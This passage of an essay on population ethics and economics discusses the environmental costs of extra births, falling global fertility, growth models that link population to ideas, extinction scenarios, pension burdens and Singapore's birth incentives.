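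However, carbon makes up more than half of the footprint behind the 1.6 figure, so reaching net zero would close much of the gap without any change in population. The remaining problem is the use of land and water and the loss of wildlife, which the figure does not measure well because it does not distinguish a field that replaced a rainforest from one that replaced a car park.

Part of Spears and Geruso's argument still applies to these problems. Lower birth rates now will do little to save a forest that would otherwise disappear by 2050. But unlike its effect on carbon, population's effect on land does not vanish later. With the same diets and crop yields, the larger population in 2200 would need 90% more farmland than the smaller one. If better yields cut the farmland needed per person by 0.5% a year, the larger population would use about two thirds of today's farmland and the smaller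 one about a third. Both would then leave more room for wildlife than there is now, but the smaller population would leave considerably more.

Kuruc (2026), who also worked on the climate modelling, argues that the direct environmental benefits of a smaller population would be negligible. According to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Demographic Headwinds* (2026), Kuruc thinks that shortages of natural resources have little effect on modern living standards, and that protecting the environment takes inventors, taxpayers and political will, all of which a shrinking population may lack. In Eden and Kuruc's (2023) model, more people must share limited resources but also produce more ideas, and a larger population raises income per person in the long run.

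Income per person is the wrong measure for someone who cares about other species for their own sake, because a country can become richer by replacing a wetland with housing. Kuruc may be right that people will not run short of resources, while Oreskes is right that more people leave less room for other species.

In "Why pronatalism fails the planetary health test", published in 2026, Céline Delacroix and twelve co-authors object on environmental grounds to pronatalism, which is support for policies to raise birth rates. In the University of Ottawa's *Global population policies should take planetary health into account*, Delacroix complains that debates about falling fertility rarely consider the climate, biodiversity or the depletion of resources. She and her co-authors think governments can cope with ageing populations through progressive taxes, easier labour migration and a larger role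 for older people. If they are right, extra births bring a smaller economic benefit than governments suppose. This doesn't settle how much environmental harm the births would do, though the effects on land and wildlife are better grounds for concern than long-run warming.

### An extra billion people

Even a precise estimate of the environmental harm would not settle whether the births were good. In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) calculated the cost of keeping warming below two degrees with populations of different sizes. The Economist reports the yearly cost as $481 per person for a 2050 population of 9.7 billion, and $471 for one of 8.7 billion.

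If 8.7 billion people each pay the extra $10, they lose $87 billion a year, or $87 for each of the additional billion people. This is consistent with Princeton University's (2017) statement that a smaller population could save tens of billions of dollars or more a year.

Scovronick and colleagues compared the total view, with future wellbeing discounted, and the average view. They found that the smaller population saves money on both, but that whether it makes the world better overall depends on which view one accepts. The figures show why:

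- On the total view, the question is whether a year of an extra person's life is worth more than a loss of $87 to everyone else. If the life is good, it almost certainly is.
- On the average view, the extra people improve the world only if they are better off than average by enough to make up for the $10.
- On a neutral level set above the wellbeing of most of the extra people, their lives make the world worse even before anyone pays the $87.
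- If their lives fall within a neutral range, they can easily cancel a loss of $10 each, so neither population is better.

Someone who places no value on the extra lives will prefer the smaller population, unless each extra person benefits others by more than $87 a year. The $87 covers only the cost of cutting emissions, and leaves out land, water and wildlife, as well as any new ideas.

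## Falling fertility, 2014 to 2026

Enke put a price on births when many populations were on course to double within a few decades. Most people now live in countries heading toward population decline. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, which summarises the UN's 2024 projections. The UN projects that the world's population will rise to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

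Replacement fertility is about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that 131 of the 237 countries and areas the UN tracks are below that level, and that about 68% of the world's people live in them. The UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

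Some economists think the UN's figures are too high. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they put global replacement at about 2.2 births per woman because more children die young in poor countries. The current rate is roughly the same. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does. In 37 countries with recent data, births were 9.3% below the UN's projection.

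The steepest falls are in poor and middle-income countries. Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that Tokyo now has a higher birth rate than Mexico City or Bogotá. The lowest rates are still in East and Southeast Asia, with about 0.8 births per woman in South Korea and 0.87 in Singapore in 2025. At Singapore's rate and without migration, 100 young adults would have about 41 children, 17 grandchildren and 7 great-grandchildren.

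Lasting low fertility also limits how many people will ever live. Suppose 4 billion people are born over the next 30 years, which is close to the current pace, and each later generation is R times the size of the one before. Then:

future births = 4 billion / (1 − R)

If women have 1.8 children each, R is about 0.86 and there will be 28 billion more births. If they have 1.2, there will be about 9 billion more. In *After the Spike*, Spears and Geruso count 120 billion births so far and estimate that the total will stay below 150 billion if humanity continues on its present path. Geruso and Spears (2023) had already contrasted such projections with the hope, which they share with some philosophers, that a vast number of excellent lives lie ahead.

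### Two kinds of benefit

The philosopher Toby Ord complained that people discussed population almost entirely in terms of costs. In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) divides the benefits of extra people into instrumental benefits, which are good effects on others, and intrinsic benefits, which are the value of the new people's own lives.

Ord thinks the most important instrumental benefits may come from what he calls information goods, such as songs, software and scientific discoveries. A song can please everyone who hears it, so it is worth more in a larger world, whereas a hammer helps one user at a time and its value hardly depends on the size of the population. Doubling the population may not double the value produced, because the easiest discoveries come first and nobody has time to hear every song. But a doubled population could keep today's output of information goods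 while their makers worked 20 hours a week instead of 40.

To show the intrinsic benefits of a billion people, Ord notes that fewer than that have ever lived in Britain and Ireland. Ord thinks it would have been a great loss if those islands had stayed empty, even if their inhabitants had never affected anyone else. But Benatar pointed out that nobody mourns the happy people missing from uninhabited islands. The two examples may draw different reactions because readers know something about the people of Britain and Ireland and can think of particular lives that would be missing. This could mean either that people overlook the value of lives they cannot picture, or that they wrongly treat their attachment to actual people as a reason to want more people, and Ord's example does not settle which.

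### *After the Spike*

Spears and Geruso's 2025 book makes both kinds of argument against letting the population shrink. Apart from its reply about climate change, the case has three main premises:

1. People produce ideas, and one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else.
2. People share fixed costs, so things that few people want become available only when there are enough customers.
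3. It is better if there are more good lives, other things being equal.

Their example of an idea is Kangaroo Mother Care, in which mothers keep very small babies warm against their skin. Doctors in Colombia developed it in 1978, many others refined it, and it now saves babies in India. Their example of a fixed cost is pie. Nobody would bother to bake one if there were no neighbours to share it, so having fewer neighbours would not leave more pie for you.

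Someone who believes in neutrality can accept the first two premises, since both concern effects on others. If an extra person has a good life and benefits others, the total view and neutrality both favour the birth. They can conflict only if the birth makes others worse off. The third premise therefore matters most if Spears and Geruso are wrong about the first two.

The non-identity problem complicates this agreement. Narveson's principle covers the benefits of a higher birth rate to people alive today, but it is hard to apply to the prosperity of distant generations, because a higher birth rate now changes who will be alive in 200 years.

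To support the third premise, Spears and Geruso ask readers to imagine that half the people they know and love had never existed. Readers would not miss anyone, but they can still be glad that those people exist. A sceptic can answer that, by the same reasoning, everyone would be sad not to have twice as many friends. Gladness about actual friends need not imply sadness about missing ones, but then the gladness is weaker evidence that the missing lives would have made the world better.

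### How growth models link people to ideas

Economists have built the first premise into standard models of growth. In a simplified version:

yearly growth of technology = θ × N / A^β

Here N is the population, A is the level of technology, and θ measures how good people are at finding new ideas. If β is above zero, progress gets harder as technology advances. Doubling the population doubles the rate of growth at a given level of technology.

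Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, solves this equation for the level of technology at a given date:

A^β = starting level^β + βθ × (person-years lived so far)

In 2022 the economist Charles Jones concluded that a permanently shrinking population would bring growth to an end. In his argument, technology depends only on how many person-years people have lived, regardless of when, where a person-year is one person living for one year. If the population shrinks by 1% a year from 8 billion, people will live only about 800 billion more person-years, so technology can never pass a certain level.

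That end could be a long way off. Of the 2% yearly growth in American income per head over recent decades, Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points to population growth and about 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research. That share can keep rising for some time even if the population falls.

### Bringing lives forward

Kuruc accepts these models but denies that they show larger populations make people's lives better. He starts from a remark by the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote in 1968 that he would not halve the population of the past for fear of losing Mozart. Suppose one birth in 10 billion produces a Mozart. People then wait 100 years on average if there are 100 million births a year, and 200 years if there are 50 million. Either way, about 10 billion people are born before Mozart is, because the smaller population waits longer but has fewer births each year.

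The same holds when lives overlap. In another of Kuruc's examples, 20 billion people will each live for 100 years, and an invention arrives after 1 trillion person-years:

| | Half live in each century | All live in the first century |
|---|---|---|
| Invention arrives | after 100 years | after 50 years |
| Person-years without it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Person-years with it | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

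In the first history, half the people live without the invention and half have it all their lives. In the second, everyone has it for half their life. Someone who values equality may prefer the second, but the total benefit is the same.

The result depends on ideas arriving in exact proportion to population. If researchers who live at the same time often duplicate one another's work, doubling the population might raise the number of ideas per year by only 68%. That would mean 16% fewer ideas per person-year and a worse life for each person in the larger population. But people may also forget old ideas, in which case it is better to live close in time to those who discovered them, and this favours larger populations. With the same amount of duplication, Kuruc finds that larger populations make lives worse if 0.1% of knowledge disappears each year but better if 0.3% does. The evidence isn't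 good enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

Kuruc (2024), in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes fixed costs that arise once from those that recur. Humanity has to invent a product only once, however its people are spread over time. But someone has to learn a rare surgical skill in every generation, and a larger generation can share that cost among more people. The second premise of *After the Spike* therefore still holds for recurring costs. The opposite is true of resources that nature renews at a fixed rate each year, since more people alive at once means less for each.

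Kuruc identifies people by their place in the order of births, and this matters for neutrality. Suppose technology gives the first person ever born a wellbeing of 60, the second 70, the third 80 and the fourth 90. Without an extra birth, Ann, Ben and Cal have 60, 70 and 80. If Eve is born before them, she has 60 and they have 70, 80 and 90:

| Place in the order of births | Without Eve | With Eve |
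|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, 60 | Eve, 60 |
| Second | Ben, 70 | Ann, 70 |
| Third | Cal, 80 | Ben, 80 |
| Fourth | nobody | Cal, 90 |

If we compare lives by place, no life has improved and there is one more life, at 90. If we compare them by name, Ann, Ben and Cal have each gained 10. The total rises by 90 either way, so a supporter of the total view need not choose between the comparisons. A believer in neutrality must choose, because Eve's birth is worth 30 if she is the extra person and nothing if the extra person is whoever comes fourth. In reality an early birth changes who exists later, so after a few generations there may be nobody who, like Ann, Ben and Cal, would exist whether or not the birth happened.

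### What would end humanity

On the total view, the value of a larger population depends on whether it increases the number of people who ever live or only brings lives forward. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, compares a world of 100 people with a world of 500, where living standards jump after 100,000 person-years. The smaller world reaches the jump in 1,000 years and the larger one in 200. If an asteroid kills everyone in year 500, the smaller world has had 50,000 person-years, all before the jump, while the larger has had 250,000, including 150,000 after it.

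Kuruc and fellow economist Loren Fryxell have also developed a more pessimistic case, in which people make enough progress after 200 billion lives to invent a technology that soon kills everyone. So far there have been 120 billion births, so 80 billion remain. These will take about 600 years at 4 billion births per generation, or about 300 years at 8 billion. An extra birth today makes the end come slightly sooner but does not change the total number of lives, so it adds no value even on the total view.

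When both kinds of ending are possible, Kuruc gives the expected value of adding a person as:

value = chance that an outside event ends humanity × wellbeing of the last person

If the chance is 10% and the last person would have a wellbeing of 90, an extra birth is worth 9, far less than the 60 that the new person's own life might contain. Forecasters in a large study that Kuruc cites put the chance of human extinction this century at between 1% and 6%, but attributed only 0.004% of that to natural causes.

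Kuruc's results for several possible endings can be translated into verdicts on the total view, assuming that lives are good:

| What ends humanity | Researchers mostly duplicate work | Ideas keep pace with people | Researchers help one another, or knowledge fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside event, such as an asteroid | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| A fatal technology | beneficial | neutral | harmful |
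| One malicious person, with equal risk from each life | harmful | neutral | beneficial |
| Fertility that stays below replacement | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |

More people are also beneficial if technology mainly reduces danger, for example by deflecting asteroids. If the danger comes from too many people being alive at once, whether more people are beneficial depends on how fast the risk rises with population.

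When researchers help one another, a larger population speeds up ideas more than births, so fewer people live before the fatal technology arrives. If ideas arrived at the same pace regardless of population size, as automated research might make possible, extra people would not bring the end closer, and their births would be beneficial.

Kuruc thinks that the neutral cases may be likelier than any other single case, but that larger populations are still beneficial in expectation because they are better in so many of the other cases. The example with Fryxell also assumes that humanity will reach 200 billion births. On the path Spears and Geruso describe, the total stays below 150 billion, so preventing this decline could add more than 50 billion lives before the fatal invention. Such an invention also may not exist, or may not follow from a fixed number of lives. If governments need a certain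 number of years to learn to control dangerous technology, a larger population would give them less time.

### Living with fewer workers

The most immediate effects of falling fertility are on pensions and care. Fernandez-Villaverde's interview with the Hoover Institution deals with the shrinking number of working-age people, which will hold back economies almost everywhere. A simplified population shows the scale. Suppose people work from 20 to 65, die at 85 and have children at 30 on average, and that birth rates have been constant for a long time:

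| Births per woman | Children per 100 workers | Retired people per 100 workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 44 | 44 | 89 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 63 | 94 |
| 0.87 | 16 | 109 | 125 |

If workers fund pensions worth half the average wage, they must contribute 22% of their wages at replacement fertility, 32% at 1.5 births per woman and 55% at Singapore's rate. An extra child eventually becomes a contributor, a benefit to others that Enke's heavy discounting reduced to almost nothing. The child also grows old and claims a pension, so one birth relieves the system only temporarily unless later generations are larger too.

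Critics who are relaxed about decline say societies can adapt, and the table supports them at moderately low fertility. At 1.5 births per woman, raising the retirement age to 70 brings the number of retired people per 100 workers down to 43. Having fewer children to support also offsets much of the extra burden, though old people may cost more to look after than children. Adapting would be much harder at Singapore's rate, where people would have to work until almost 75.

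Income per person does not have to fall when a population shrinks. Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* points out that even total output can grow if productivity rises faster than employment falls. Japan's population has been shrinking for 15 years and China's for four.

Other critics would welcome a much smaller population. Crooked Timber's *What if there were far fewer people?* (2024) suggests that wildlife could recover, and asks why slower growth should mean lower wellbeing. Ord had predicted widespread agreement that a world of fewer than a billion people would be underpopulated. But Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025) argues that such a world would be about as densely settled as urban and regional Australia is now, and could still have a city the size of London.

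This is a good answer to the fear that a billion people could not keep a modern society going. Spears and Geruso can reply that nobody has seen a complex economy run with so few people, because modern specialisation developed while the population was growing. The critics also have to explain why the population would stop at a billion, since with fertility fixed at 1.5 it would keep falling by more than a quarter each generation.

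Another objection is that "more good lives" leaves out the bad ones. At current rates, doubling the population would raise the number of people with depression from 280 million to 560 million, and annual suicides from 700,000 to 1.4 million. It would also mean more farmed animals. Spears and Geruso's third premise applies only to good lives, so it cannot by itself show that a larger population is better. But for each person with depression, more than 25 people live without it. To conclude that the whole increase is bad, a critic has to weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness, or show that the typical life contains far more suffering than people think.

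### Whether low fertility will last

To end humanity, low fertility would have to last for centuries, through changes nobody can foresee. Ord recalls that Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s, but new crops and fertilisers soon greatly increased harvests.

High-fertility groups are another reason to expect a recovery. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group whose women have 4.2 children each, so that it doubles every generation, while other women have 1.5. The total population would shrink for about 110 years, to roughly 41% of its starting size, and then begin to grow again. About 20 years later, the two groups would be the same size. This happens only if the children stay in the group and keep having large families. If half of them leave each generation, the group stops growing.

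Spears and Geruso answer that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too. They also report that lifetime births per woman have dropped below 1.9 in 26 countries and have not returned to replacement level in any of them. This is good evidence that a recovery will not come soon, but it covers only a few generations. Low fertility might also reinforce itself, since governments may do less for parents when fewer voters have children.

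Even if the population recovers, births today could have lasting effects. Alexandrie and Eden find in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that, in standard population models, some measures other than preventing extinction also have lasting benefits and can be at least as cost-effective. Sceptics reply that the long-run population may depend on resources or on new ways of creating people, in which case the effect of a birth today would eventually fade.

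### Paying for births

Someone can think that more births would be good without thinking that governments should try to bring them about. Spears and Geruso argue for more births but reject coercion. People who believe in neutrality can still support help for parents, because many couples end up with fewer children than they say in surveys that they want, and helping them have another child benefits the couples themselves. These surveys are hard to interpret, however, because people may be assuming a stable relationship, affordable childcare and no damage to the mother's career when they say how many children they want.

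Cash has not reversed the trend in Singapore. Aris reports that the government committed almost S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year. The birth rate had fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and births had dropped below 30,000 a year for the first time. The rate might have fallen further without the incentives, so the decline doesn't show that they had no effect. Aris calls Singapore the "control group" for the theory that people would have more children if they could afford them, but a control group would be a similar country without the incentives. South Korea's rate has risen for two years in a row, but that doesn't show that its policies work either.

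Singapore's budget comes to roughly S$230,000 for every birth. The cost of each additional birth is much higher, because most of the children would have been born anyway:

cost per extra birth = total spending / births that would not otherwise have happened

Each extra birth costs the government about S$2.3 million if the incentives account for a tenth of births, or about S$780,000 if they account for three tenths. The cost to society is smaller, because much of the money goes to families who can use it. Spears and Geruso think that financial support for parents helps a little but cannot restore replacement fertility by itself, and that attempts to restrict people's choices make matters worse.
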